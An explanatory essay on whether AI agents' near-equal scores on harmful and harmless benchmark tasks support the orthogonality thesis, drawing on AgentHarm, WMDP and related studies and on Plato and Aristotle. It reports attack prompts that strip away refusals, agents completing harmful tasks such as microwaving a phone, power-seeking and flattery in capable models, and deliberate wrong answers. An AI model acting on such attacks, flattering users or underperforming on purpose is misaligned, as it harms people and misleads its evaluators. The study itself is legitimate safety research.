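# Shared skills as a confound when AI performance on harmful and harmless tasks is compared

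## What is compared, and what is the comparison taken to show?

A language-model agent is an AI system in which a language model works through a task step by step, using tools such as a search engine or an email account. Researchers test such agents on pairs of tasks, one harmful and one harmless, that require similar steps. An agent that complies with the harmful request usually does the task about as well as the harmless one. This matters for security because an agent that is good at useful work can then also be good at harmful work. The finding also seems to bear on the philosophical question of whether a very intelligent being could have any goal at all or whether intelligence brings good values with it. It is hard to interpret on that question because harmful and harmless tasks draw largely on the same skills, so equal scores may show only that a model able to write a harmless email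 can also write a harmful one.

### The orthogonality thesis

The usual starting point for the philosophical question is the orthogonality thesis. The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012): "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." This means that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go together with "more or less any final goal", where a final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake rather than as a step towards something else.

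Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Someone who plans superbly for a pointless or cruel end is fully intelligent by this definition, even if we think them unwise. His examples include a machine whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and another whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclips.

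Bostrom's claim is about which pairings are possible. He does not hold that all of them are likely, or that engineers would find it easy to give a superintelligent machine the goal they intended. He also allows exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid will probably not stay intelligent for long. He argues that objective moral facts would not refute the thesis, even if they motivated everyone who fully grasped them, because an agent might be an excellent planner and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

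Stuart Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, considers the literal wording too strong. Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as the wish to be much less efficient, and others are so complex that the agent might need twenty years each time it checked what its goal was. He therefore defends a restricted version, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided the goal is of feasible complexity and does not refer intrinsically to the agent's intelligence. He makes a weaker claim about machines that people could actually build, that high intelligence puts very little constraint on their final goals.

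Armstrong cites several arguments against the thesis. The philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that every agent must respect the freedom and well-being of other agents, and András Kornai took that argument as a starting point for work on machine morality. Mark Waser holds that any AI given a few mild constraints at the start will drift towards certain moralities. These claims are about what an intelligent agent would want or choose to do, not about how well it would do a harmful job if it tried.

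### Unwilling and unable

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further to behave as an assistant. The later training includes safety training. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, a paper by researchers in a fellowship programme run with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, summarises the aim of safety training as making the model helpful, honest and harmless even when a user asks for something harmful. Users see the result when the model refuses such a request, often with a sentence such as "I can't help with that".

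A score of zero on a harmful task may reflect a lack of skill or an objection to the task, just as a person who says "I can't" when asked for a forged document may be unable or unwilling to make one. The stated reason helps somewhat in telling the two apart. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts agents' refusals into those that cite the harm in the request, those that cite only a lack of the necessary tools, those that cite both, and those that give no reason.

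There is good evidence that refusals often have little to do with ability. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet* reports that, in pilot tests of Claude Opus 4.6 on a graphical computer interface, Anthropic saw kinds of misuse that were absent or much rarer in plain conversation. The model had the same knowledge in both settings, but its tendency to refuse carried over only in part. Models of similar strength also differ greatly in which requests they accept. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, the research organisation FAR.AI asked three leading models to argue for plainly harmful things. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had tried 35% of the time. These differences do not show that GPT-5.1 is a worse writer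 than the Gemini models.

Developers who want to measure dangerous ability therefore also train "helpful-only" versions of their models, which comply with every request, however harmful. The system card (technical report) for Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, 2026) describes tests on both safety-trained and helpful-only snapshots.

Outside researchers rarely have access to such versions, and the best substitute is a harmless twin of each harmful task. If an agent completes the twin but not the harmful task, inability is probably not the reason. In *SEAM*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave computer-operating agents office errands, such as booking a spa session for a client. In the harmful version, the client is pregnant and the hot tub is hotter than her medical advice allows; in the twin, the tub is cooler and the booking is safe. General-purpose agents running on models such as Kimi K3 and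 DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed between 91.8% and 99.6% of the harmless twins, so inability cannot explain many of the harmful bookings they did not make. Inability can also be mistaken for caution. GPT-6.1-sol, at high reasoning effort, took the harmful action in only 0.2% of runs, but this is little evidence of caution because it got stuck in loops and ran out of steps in 93% of them.

### AgentHarm

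The best-known set of such pairs is *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024). Developers have long since replaced the models tested, but later studies still use its tasks. It has 110 base tasks, ten in each of 11 categories of harm, including fraud, cybercrime, harassment and disinformation. Variants with less detail, or with a hint about which tool to use first, bring the total to 440. Each task needs two to eight tools, usually in a fixed order, with the output of one feeding the next. The researchers wrote a harmless counterpart on the same topic for every harmful task, to measure an agent's ability without refusals lowering the score.

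In one published pair of tasks, the harmful task is to find someone who makes forged passports and email an order with a customer's personal details. The harmless task is to find the official consular website and email a report of a lost passport, again with personal details. Both tasks require the agent to search, find a contact and write a message.

The score measures how much of a task the agent completes, with partial credit. For the forged passport, a program checks whether the agent used all three expected tools, whether it used them in the right order, and whether it sent the email to the right address. A second language model checks only whether the email contains the right request. Some pairs of tasks share their tools and even their grading function. For example, the same function grades two tasks in the drugs category that require a simple marketplace website, one for illegal drugs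 and the other for handmade crafts.

When asked directly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85.2% of the harmful tasks and scored 13.5% overall, which reflects its willingness far more than its skill. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore added an attack prompt, which cut its refusals to 16.7%, and calculated a non-refusal score, the average over only the runs in which the model did not refuse. On that measure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9% on harmful tasks and 82% on harmless ones. GPT-4o, which still refused 13.6% of the harmful tasks, scored 84.2% and 89.9%. Weak models did about equally badly on both sets; Gemini 1.0 Pro scored 39.0% and 39.7%. Mistral Large 2 may offer the clearest comparison, because it refused only 1.1% of the harmful tasks without an attack prompt, so hardly any runs had to be dropped. It scored 83.0% on the remaining harmful tasks and 77.7% on the harmless set.

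Andriushchenko and colleagues call the AgentHarm tasks proxies for harm. The tools are synthetic, so the search engine returns prepared results and no email leaves the test, which makes the tasks easier and less realistic. The researchers describe the tasks as relatively easy and say they require only basic abilities, well short of those needed for the long, open-ended work in more demanding evaluations. They also note that a fully successful run can sometimes score below 100%, so an average in the eighties may be close to the practical ceiling. If harmful work is harder than harmless work only at a high level of difficulty, AgentHarm results would probably not show the difference.

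### Results on later models

Reruns by other groups mostly show the same pattern, with some conspicuous exceptions. Princeton's HAL leaderboard lists independent runs on models from 2024 on its page *AgentHarm Benchmark*. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), which is mainly about safeguards for agents, includes a rerun on newer models. All the figures below come from runs without an attack prompt.

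| Model | Source | Harmful tasks refused | Non-refusal score, harmful | Non-refusal score, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | *AgentHarm Benchmark* | 47.2% | 82.6% | 82.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | *AgentHarm Benchmark* | 88.1% | 92.0% | 80.5% |
| o1 | *AgentHarm Benchmark* | 75.6% | 54.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* | 11.4% | 86.3% | 87.0% |
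| Kimi K2.5 | *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* | 60.8% | 93.1% | 92.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* | 33.0% | 82.7% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* | 77.3% | 52.1% | 85.4% |

Two OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-5.1, did much worse on the harmful tasks even when they did not refuse. A third, GPT 5.2, showed the same pattern in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026), which studies how personal details about the user affect agents. In the AgentHarm baseline, run without those details, GPT 5.2 refused 48.9% of the harmful tasks and scored 10.1% on them overall. It therefore averaged at most about 20% on the harmful runs it did not refuse, compared with 62.3% overall on the harmless tasks. By contrast, DeepSeek 3.2 stopped refusing entirely when given an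 attack prompt and scored 85.3% on the harmful tasks, slightly higher than any model in the study scored on the harmless ones.

The OpenAI gaps probably don't show, or at least not mainly, that these models are worse at harmful work, because a model can be unwilling without explicitly refusing. Andriushchenko and colleagues saw GPT-4o accept a task, make the first tool call and then write a respectful message where the task demanded a derogatory one. A judge looking for refusals may not count such a run as one, but the grader will still mark it down. Something similar may have happened with GPT-5.1. Its totals add up only if the runs counted as refusals scored about 13% on average, so the model must often have done part of a job before it declined. For Kimi K2.5 the corresponding figure is under 1%.

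AgentHarm's private tasks, which the researchers did not publish, show the same pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's non-refusal score on them was 37.4% when it was asked directly and 80.7% with the attack prompt. The attack cannot have taught the model anything useful about fraud. Some of the increase may come from the different mix of tasks in each average, but lingering reluctance is a natural explanation for much of the rest. A low non-refusal score is therefore weak evidence of inability, and the near-equal scores of the more compliant models are a better guide to what the systems can do.

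### From equal scores to orthogonality

Andriushchenko and colleagues wanted to know whether an attack that overcomes refusals also damages the agent's abilities, and found that it mostly does not. They do not conclude that these near-equal scores support Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. A reader with that thesis in mind may draw that conclusion, but it requires several further steps.

1. When an agent does not refuse, it completes harmful tasks about as well as matched harmless ones.
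2. Completion scores measure intelligence in Bostrom's sense: skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning.
3. If an agent's intelligence depended on the goodness of the end it served, the agent would score lower on the harmful tasks.
4. So intelligence serves harmful and harmless ends equally well.
5. What holds for the tasks that users assign also holds for an agent's own final goals.
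6. So more or less any level of intelligence could go together with more or less any final goal.

At best, the scores make the thesis more probable, and how much more depends on how surprising they would be if the thesis were false. They don't prove it, because the thesis covers nearly every possible goal and 110 tasks are a tiny sample of those.

An agent's performance on assigned tasks is weak evidence of its final goals, because it does those tasks on instruction, whatever its own goals are. Armstrong offers a rough test for having a goal: if an agent ends up making ice cream from very different starting positions, ice cream is among its goals. An agent that orders a forged passport on request and reports a lost one on request fails this test for both tasks. If it has a final goal at all, that goal is more likely to be something like doing what the user asks. The Washington think tank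 CSIS similarly points out in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that a model can be dangerous without being misaligned, for instance when it obediently helps a malicious user.

The objection from shared skills targets step 3, the expectation that scores would be lower on harmful tasks if the thesis were false. Skill overlap is the share of what a harmful task requires that harmless tasks also require. In the passport pair it is almost total, because an agent that can find a consulate's address and write to it can do the same with a forger's. That leaves hardly any part of the task where a link between intelligence and good ends could affect the score. Overlap therefore looks like a confound, a factor that would produce the observed result whether or not the hypothesis being tested is true. Suppose Gewirth was right, and no sufficiently intelligent agent could keep a final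 goal of harming people. A present-day model that agreed to email a forger would still write a competent email, because it learned to write emails from ordinary correspondence. Equal scores would then be as likely if the orthogonality thesis were false as if it were true, so they could not show which is the case, unless, as a defender of the thesis might reply, a skill that works for any end is what Bostrom means by intelligence.

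## What makes a task harmful: its aim, its target or the know-how it needs?

How much skill a harmful task shares with harmless work depends on what makes it harmful. Sometimes only the aim is bad. Sometimes the same work would be fine on a different target or with permission. Other tasks require distinctively harmful know-how, meaning knowledge or ability that harmless tasks rarely require.

### Aim, target and know-how

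Suppose a company sends its customers a routine letter saying that it has changed banks and giving the new account number. A fraudster could steal from those customers by sending the same letter with a different account number. Anyone able to write one letter can write the other, so a test of letter-writing would give the same result for both.

In much of computer security, permission determines whether a task is harmful. Companies pay penetration testers to break into their networks and report the weaknesses. Someone who does the same to a stranger's network commits a crime, perhaps using the same commands. A language model given only a network address often cannot tell whether it has permission, and when it cannot, permission has no effect on how well it performs. If it can tell, it may refuse, but a refusal reflects its willingness rather than its skill.

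A stranger's network may be harder to break into because the owner hasn't provided a plan of it and the staff will throw an intruder out. These difficulties come from the conditions of the job rather than the lack of permission, since a penetration tester faces them too when a client withholds the plan and doesn't warn the staff.

Much of the work of making a chemical weapon is ordinary chemistry, but some of it depends on facts about particular substances that most chemists never have a reason to learn. We should expect a language model to be less competent at this part than at ordinary chemistry, because it learns mostly from what people write, and people write far less about these facts than about medicines or paint. A model could therefore be an excellent chemist and still fail at making a chemical weapon. Its failure would not show that a harmful aim makes a model less competent, since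 it might do just as badly at restoring medieval stained glass if it had read equally little about that.

No sharp line separates distinctively harmful know-how from the rest, because almost any dangerous knowledge has some lawful use. Inspectors who check that a country has destroyed its chemical weapons, for example, need to know a good deal about them. Predictions of competence should therefore rest on how rarely a learner encounters the knowledge, rather than on whether any honest person has it.

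Few tasks in AgentHarm require such knowledge. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose explicitly malicious tasks that an agent can carry out entirely on a computer, and left out those that could equally well serve a legitimate purpose. The harmful aim is therefore clear from the request, but it adds little to the skill required. In the forged-passport task, the agent only has to find a forger and send an order, and the forger does the difficult work.

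### Four harmful tasks taken apart

The table below divides four harmful tasks into component skills and names a harmless occupation that uses each skill. It is based on common knowledge about these jobs, not on measurement, and someone else might reasonably divide the tasks differently.

| Harmful task | Component skill | Harmless occupation that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Coding: breaking into a stranger's network | Finding mistakes in other people's code | Software tester |
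| | Working out how the machines connect | Network administrator |
| | Checking whether a weakness lets an outsider in | Penetration tester |
| | Avoiding notice | Security specialist who rehearses attacks for a client |
| Chemistry: making a banned toxic substance | Finding and understanding technical papers | Research chemist |
| | Planning a series of reactions | Pharmaceutical chemist |
| | Handling poisonous materials safely | Pesticide plant operator |
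| | Checking purity | Quality-control analyst |
| | Knowing how the substance works as a weapon | Weapons inspector, and hardly anyone else |
| Persuasion: talking someone out of their savings | Learning what a person wants and fears | Counsellor |
| | Writing clear, friendly messages | Advertising copywriter |
| | Answering doubts | Salesperson |
| | Keeping up a false identity for weeks | Undercover police officer |
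| Document fraud: making a forged passport | Reproducing a layout and typefaces | Graphic designer |
| | Printing on special materials | Banknote printer |
| | Knowing what officials look for | Border officer |
| | Imitating security features without the genuine materials | Hardly anyone, though forensic examiners study the results |

Most of these skills belong to large, ordinary occupations, but some are less common. An undercover officer deceives people and a penetration tester breaks into systems, and we count both jobs as harmless because someone authorised the work. A model can learn plenty about their skills from memoirs, novels and security manuals, while detailed knowledge of chemical weapons is much harder to find.

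Counting shared skills would be a poor way to measure overlap between tasks, because one missing skill may stop a whole project. A person with four of the five chemistry skills needed for a weapon may still be unable to make one. A harmful task can therefore share most of its skills with harmless work and still depend on the few it doesn't share. Partial credit can hide this dependence. If a grader gives points for finding the papers, planning the reactions and checking the purity, an agent that lacks the decisive knowledge will still score well, and about as well as it does on a harmless task.

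### Plato on liars and thieves

The idea that one skill can serve opposite ends goes back at least to Plato. In his *Hippias Minor*, the celebrated expert Hippias admires Homer's Achilles for his truthfulness and looks down on Odysseus as a liar. He thinks the truthful man and the liar are complete opposites. Socrates gets him to agree that liars must have some intelligence, since someone who had no power to deceive would not be a liar.

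Socrates then asks Hippias, who is good at arithmetic, to think about three times seven hundred. Hippias can give the right answer faster than anyone. He can also give a wrong answer every time if he wants to, whereas an ignorant person who tried to lie might accidentally give the right answer, 2,100. So the person best able to tell the truth about a sum is also best able to lie about it. Socrates makes the same argument for geometry and astronomy, and challenges Hippias to find any art for which it fails.

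A language model that guesses at random on a long test with four choices per question will get about a quarter of the answers right, so a model that gets nearly all of them wrong can probably identify the right answers and is avoiding them.

Later in the dialogue, Socrates argues that someone who fails on purpose is better at a thing than someone who cannot help failing. A good runner can run slowly by choice. A doctor who harms patients deliberately knows more medicine than one who harms them by mistake. Socrates then treats justice as a power or kind of knowledge too, and concludes that whoever does wrong on purpose, "if there be such a man", must be the good man. Hippias cannot agree, and Socrates says he cannot agree with himself either. One can avoid the conclusion by denying that anyone does wrong willingly, which the "if" allows, or by denying that being good is a skill.

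In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates uses a similar argument against Polemarchus, who thinks that justice means helping friends and harming enemies. The boxer who is best at landing a blow is also best at guarding against one. Whoever knows best how to guard against a disease is also "most cunning to communicate it and escape detection". A general who protects his own army well is also good at stealing a march on the enemy. Socrates concludes that a skilful guard of anything is also a skilful thief of it, so the just man, if he is an expert at guarding money, must be an expert at stealing it. Polemarchus replies that he no longer knows what he meant.

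These examples are less convincing than the arithmetic one. To lie reliably about a sum, a person needs only to know the sum. A night watchman may know how burglars get into a warehouse but be unable to climb through the window himself. Guarding and stealing both require knowing the weak points, but each also requires skills the other doesn't, and the overlap between harmful and harmless tasks will vary from one trade to another.

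### Aristotle on skill and desire

Aristotle, in *Metaphysics*, calls the proof in *Hippias Minor* misleading because it assumes that anyone who can deceive is a false person. In his view, a false person is someone who likes deceiving and is ready to do it. He also rejects the inference that someone who fails on purpose is good. A man who limps on purpose is better off than a lame man only because he is pretending. If he really lamed himself by choice, he would presumably be worse, and Aristotle thinks the same is true of character.

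Elsewhere in the same work, Aristotle explains why a skill can produce opposite results. Heat can only make things hotter, but medicine can produce either health or disease. He reasons that knowing what a thing is also means knowing what its absence is. A doctor who understands what keeps a patient well also understands, at least in outline, what would happen without it.

Fire heats whatever it can heat as soon as the two meet. Medical knowledge can produce both health and illness, so if it worked like fire, it would make the same patient well and ill at the same time. Something else has to decide between the two results, which Aristotle says is "desire or will". On his account, the doctor who cures and the doctor who poisons can have the same knowledge but want different things.

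Aristotle's claim that a skill covers a pair of opposites, such as health and disease, resembles Bostrom's claim that any level of intelligence could go with any final goal, but is much narrower. Aristotle is also writing about particular crafts, and he views good judgement in life as a whole quite differently.

### Cleverness and practical wisdom

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle uses "cleverness" to mean the ability to achieve whatever aim we have set ourselves. It deserves praise if the aim is noble, but is "mere smartness" if the aim is bad. Practical wisdom, the ability to deliberate well about what is good for human beings, requires both cleverness and a correct view of what is worth aiming at. Aristotle thinks that only a good person has that view, because wickedness deceives us about the ends from which our reasoning starts. He concludes that "it is impossible to be practically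 wise without being good".

Aristotle points out that practical wisdom also differs from a craft in how we judge deliberate mistakes. A potter who makes a crooked pot on purpose is a better potter than one who can only make crooked pots, but a person who acts badly on purpose shows less practical wisdom than one who does so by accident. This explains the error in *Hippias Minor*, where Socrates took a rule that holds for running, archery and medicine and applied it to goodness.

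Intelligence in Bostrom's sense is close to Aristotle's cleverness. If "intelligence" instead means practical wisdom, it cannot be combined with just any goal, but that is no reason to expect clever agents to be bad at harmful tasks. Aristotle says that a clever bad man will get what he set out to get, although what he gets is "a great evil". His wickedness corrupts his choice of ends but not his reasoning about the means. AgentHarm's passport task tests only the means, since the user has already chosen the end.

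### Do some skills contain a standard of good use?

One might object that healing, unlike arithmetic, is not neutral. Medicine has a purpose, and a doctor who poisons people seems to be misusing it, or not practising medicine at all. Aristotle's own text gives this objection some support, since he says that medicine concerns health by its own nature and disease only "accidentally".

Grgić (2020) argues in *Aristotle's Rational Powers and the Explanation of Action* that medicine is primarily a power to heal. The power to raise and lower an arm would be two-sided, because neither ability comes from the other. Medicine, by contrast, contains an account of health and no separate account of disease, so a doctor can cause disease only because he can produce health. Nor can a doctor, as a doctor, decide not to heal, because Aristotle holds that we deliberate only about means, and health is the doctor's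 end. On Grgić's account, a doctor who deliberately prescribes the wrong drug, or stands by knowing that the patient will get worse, is not acting as a doctor.

Even if all this is true, the poisoner is no less able. Whether we call him a doctor while he poisons someone is a question about his role, and he still knows pharmacology either way. Grgić himself holds that the doctor, as a doctor, has the power to produce both health and disease because he has the relevant knowledge. He also separates the use of a skill into a body of knowledge and the desire that leads someone to use it.

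*Rational Powers and Knowledge of Counterparts in Aristotle* (2026) makes the reply clearer by offering a different explanation of why health comes first. On this reading, Aristotle's reason has to do with definitions, though people may well have developed medicine to cure each other. Health is a single condition, the right balance of the elements in a body, while the countless ways to be ill have in common only that the balance is missing. We therefore have to define disease in terms of health, and anyone who knows what health is can work out what disease is. Aristotle also observes that people who know medicine often do not heal, and infers that something other than knowledge controls what they do. So medicine contains a standard for telling health from disease, which a poisoner needs as much as a physician does.

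Part of the objection still holds, because a single account of health does not make every kind of harm equally easy. Causing just any illness may take less skill than curing one. Grgić similarly argues that pulling down a small house of clay bricks may require no knowledge of how to build one, though demolishing a complex building certainly does. If the poisoner wants to cause a particular illness that other doctors will mistake for a natural one, he needs knowledge that an account of health does not include. Harmful tasks can therefore be easier or harder than their harmless counterparts, so a fair comparison has to match them for difficulty as well as topic.

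Grgić also describes abilities that do not fit the pattern of knowledge plus desire. Aristotle thinks that a virtue, unlike a craft, cannot be used for opposite ends. A just person is disposed to act justly, and has no neutral skill of justice that a different desire could turn to injustice. When a friendly person raises an arm to greet someone, Grgić argues, the wish to be sociable and the knowledge of how to do it belong to one disposition, and the knowledge would not work without the wish. If a task required this kind of friendliness, ill will would make an agent worse at it. Comforting a bereaved friend may be such a task. Swindling someone is not, because the victim only has to believe that the swindler cares.

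## Do harmful and harmless abilities improve together?

Dividing a harmful task into skills by common sense gives only a rough idea of how much it shares with harmless work. Researchers can also look for overlap by experiment. They can test many models to see whether scores on ordinary tests correlate with knowledge of dangerous subjects. They can also make a model better at harmless work and see whether the improvement transfers to harmful work. These methods measure skill overlap only indirectly, because they don't identify the skills a task requires, but if the overlap were small we would expect low correlations and little transfer.

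### Dangerous knowledge and general ability

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a common test of dangerous knowledge, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). Academics and technical consultants wrote its 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. They avoided the most dangerous facts and asked instead about a "precursor, neighbor, or component" of them.

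In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used WMDP in a study of whether safety tests actually measure general ability. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of reasoning, mathematics, medicine and other subjects. They rescaled the results so that every test had the same average and spread, then found the weighted sum of the 12 results that varied most across the models, known as the first principal component. It accounted for 70.8% of the variation, and a model's value on it is its capabilities score. Mixtral 8x22B, then a strong open model, scored 4.85, while the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

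Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety test, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the same order and −100% means the reverse order. They wanted a higher number to mean a safer model on every test, so on WMDP they gave lower scores to models that got more questions right. The correlations were −87.5% for biology, −81.1% for chemistry and −86.0% for computer security, which means that models with more general ability usually also answered more questions about dangerous material correctly.

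These correlations are about as strong as those for ordinary tests outside the original 12. A test of reading long passages correlated with the capabilities score at 88.8%, and a set of graduate-level science questions at 77.7%. A shared format may have raised the WMDP correlations. WMDP and at least eight of the 12 ordinary tests are multiple-choice, so skill at ruling out implausible answers would raise a model's results on both.

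Ren and colleagues warn against the jangle fallacy, the mistake of thinking that two things must differ because they have different names. "Hazardous knowledge" and "scientific knowledge" may be an example, at least on multiple-choice questions. People can also make the opposite mistake of treating two abilities as one because the same models have both. For example, ten-year-olds run faster and spell better than five-year-olds, but spelling lessons don't make children run faster.

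Moral knowledge also rose with capability, with a correlation of 82.2% on ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises everyday moral considerations. But in MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that track how far a player seeks power and does harm, more capable models tended to behave somewhat worse (−49.9%). They were also more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear (−66.8%). So models can learn what people consider wrong without becoming less inclined to do it. I would not treat these figures as the effect of capability alone, since developers' later training also shapes how a chat model behaves.

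### Why the correlations are so high

The models in *Safetywashing* are now old, but later work finds the same broad pattern. The research group Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.68 (68% on the scale above) between tests from different categories, and 0.79 between tests from the same category. The subject of a test therefore makes surprisingly little difference to which models do well on it. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten tests. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) reports 90% for 19 models on five tests of general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. For people taking a range of mental tests, the figure is typically 40–60%.

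The pattern may be weakening. On four of his tests, Krakauer found that the share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for models from September 2024 onwards, when developers began training models to reason at length. The later group has only four models, so the drop may be partly due to chance. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a second, much smaller component of borderline significance. Models that rank high on it are good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and perhaps mathematics. If that component is real, results from question-and-answer tests such as WMDP may not fully apply to agents such as those in AgentHarm.

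Much of the correlation comes from comparing very unequal models. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task. Krakauer makes the same point and adds that all these models learn from much the same text. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, estimated how much of the correlation reflects size alone. Across 19 reasoning tests, the average correlation was 0.64. When he subtracted the performance that each model's size would predict, the average fell to 0.48, and a few pairs of tests became slightly negatively correlated.

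Size could have inflated the WMDP correlations in the same way. The biology results correlated even more strongly with the amount of computing used in training (−91.1%, with the reversed scoring) than with the capabilities score. More computing means a larger model, more text to learn from, or both. Such a model will learn more about dangerous substances and about everything else, even if knowing one subject doesn't help with the other.

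A correlation also doesn't show how well the models do in absolute terms. If good values made every model score 20 points lower on harmful work than on equivalent harmless work, the two rankings would still match perfectly. The WMDP results are therefore no evidence against the coupling view, which holds that an agent's values shape its competence, so that a well-disposed agent would be worse at harmful tasks even if it tried. AgentHarm is better suited to testing this view because it compares each model with itself. A correlation also wouldn't reveal that all the models lacked some decisive piece of know-how, since no model would stand out for having it.

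### Teaching agents harmless procedures

Experimenters can avoid comparing unlike models by testing one model and changing only what they give it. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) did this with written procedures in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* Developers often give agents such procedures so that the agents don't have to work out a routine job from scratch. For example, a procedure for publishing a promotional image tells the agent to download the picture, edit it, post it and check that the post went through.

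Zhang and colleagues had a language model write these procedures from agents' successful runs on harmless tasks, with placeholders for the details of each case. They excluded all harmful requests, and agents' actions in response to them, from this process. For each new request, a search program picked the three most relevant procedures and added them to the agent's instructions.

The researchers tested five fairly small models, including Qwen3-30B and GPT-5.4-nano, with and without the procedures. The tasks came in harmless and harmful pairs from AgentHarm, LPS-Bench (long tasks on a computer) and SafeAgentBench (simulated household chores). For the harmful requests, they counted the runs in which an agent took at least one action that broke the benchmark's safety rules, and separately the runs in which it completed the harmful task. The table gives the average change across the five models,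 in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Accuracy on harmless tasks | Harmful requests with an unsafe action | Harmful tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAgentBench | +7.4 | +15.7 | +12.0 |
| AgentHarm | +10.8 | +6.1 | +2.4 |
| LPS-Bench | +12.7 | +9.0 | +4.0 |
| All three | +10.3 | +10.3 | +6.1 |

Unsafe actions became more common for every model on every benchmark. Procedures written by human experts had a similar effect, raising harmless accuracy by 8.7 points and unsafe actions by 12.7. We would expect both to rise if harmful and harmless tasks used the same skills, but their identical overall gains of 10.3 points look like a coincidence, because the benchmark where the agents' harmless work improved least was also the one where their unsafe actions increased most.

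### Added ability or added willingness?

A procedure might raise the figures for harmful tasks by showing an agent how to do something or by making it more willing to start. One agent, asked to microwave a mobile phone, recognised the danger and refused. When its instructions included harmless procedures, it still recognised the danger but put the phone in and turned the microwave on. An agent that can heat soup in a microwave already knows how to microwave a phone, so the procedures presumably affected its willingness.

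To find out what about the procedures mattered, Zhang and colleagues replaced them with randomly chosen procedures, and then with neutral text of the same length. Agents took an unsafe action on 53.4% of harmful requests with relevant procedures, 43.4% with random ones and 39.1% with neutral text. The average was 43.1% with nothing added. Extra text therefore didn't cause the increase, and random procedures barely changed the rate. The comparison doesn't show whether relevant procedures made the agents more able or more willing to carry out harmful requests, because relevant instructions are more useful than irrelevant ones and also make a request look more like an ordinary job.

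A further test on Qwen3-30B gives a better hint. The researchers replaced the procedures with records of the harmless runs that the procedures came from. The records contained much the same know-how, but the agent's rate of unsafe actions was lower than with the procedures, by 16.0 points on SafeAgentBench and about 6 on each of the other benchmarks. Perhaps a numbered list of instructions prompts an agent to act. A list may also be easier to follow than a long record, so some of the difference could still come from ability.

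We can also compare how many harmful tasks the agents started and how many they finished. The number of completed harmful tasks was about 59% of the number of runs with an unsafe action, both with and without procedures. Average accuracy on the harmless tasks rose from 53.7% without procedures to 64.0% with them, or by roughly a fifth. A similar gain on the harmful tasks would have raised the 59% to about 70%. The agents seem to have started more harmful tasks and finished the same share of them. But the extra tasks may have been harder, or the agents may have refused partway through, and either would hide a real gain in skill. Qwen3-30B went from safe to unsafe behaviour on 50 requests, and it failed to complete the harmful task in 24 of them.

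One result is hard to explain if harmful and harmless tasks simply draw on the same skills. On LPS-Bench, the procedures raised Nemotron-30B's harmless accuracy from 15.4% to 39.1%, but the share of harmful tasks it completed barely changed, from 41.8% to 41.2%. Reluctance is not an obvious explanation, since the model took unsafe actions on about two-thirds of the harmful requests both with and without the procedures. The harmless tasks may be a poor match for the harmful ones, because Zhang and colleagues had to write the harmless tasks for this benchmark themselves. Chance could also play a part, since there are only 65 pairs.

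I think the procedures increased the models' willingness more than their ability. Repeating the experiment with helpful-only models would give a clearer answer. Those models already comply, so any further gain would have to come mainly from ability.

Even if training on one task clearly improved performance on another, that would show only that the two tasks have something in common. A clerk who learns to touch-type will write both complaints and blackmail letters faster, but won't learn any secrets to use for blackmail. To show that two skills are the same, researchers would have to find that whatever improves or damages one does the same to the other. Zhang and colleagues tested only whether improvement on harmless tasks carried over to harmful ones. Studies that remove hazardous material from a model's training data can test whether damage to harmful abilities also damages harmless ones.

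### Safety tests that depend on overlap

People who test models for dangerous abilities often have to assume some overlap between harmless and harmful abilities, because they can't safely test the harmful ones directly. They use a hazard proxy, a safe test whose score is used to estimate the dangerous ability. Li and colleagues partly checked one such proxy, WMDP, using 122 biology questions they had written but considered too sensitive to publish. Two models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, answered about the same share of these correctly as of the published questions, both before and after the researchers trained them to forget hazardous biology. This is encouraging, but the check covered only two models, and the unpublished questions came from the same writing process as the published ones.

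Li and colleagues caution that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but one with a high score may still be unable to put its knowledge together in the right sequence.

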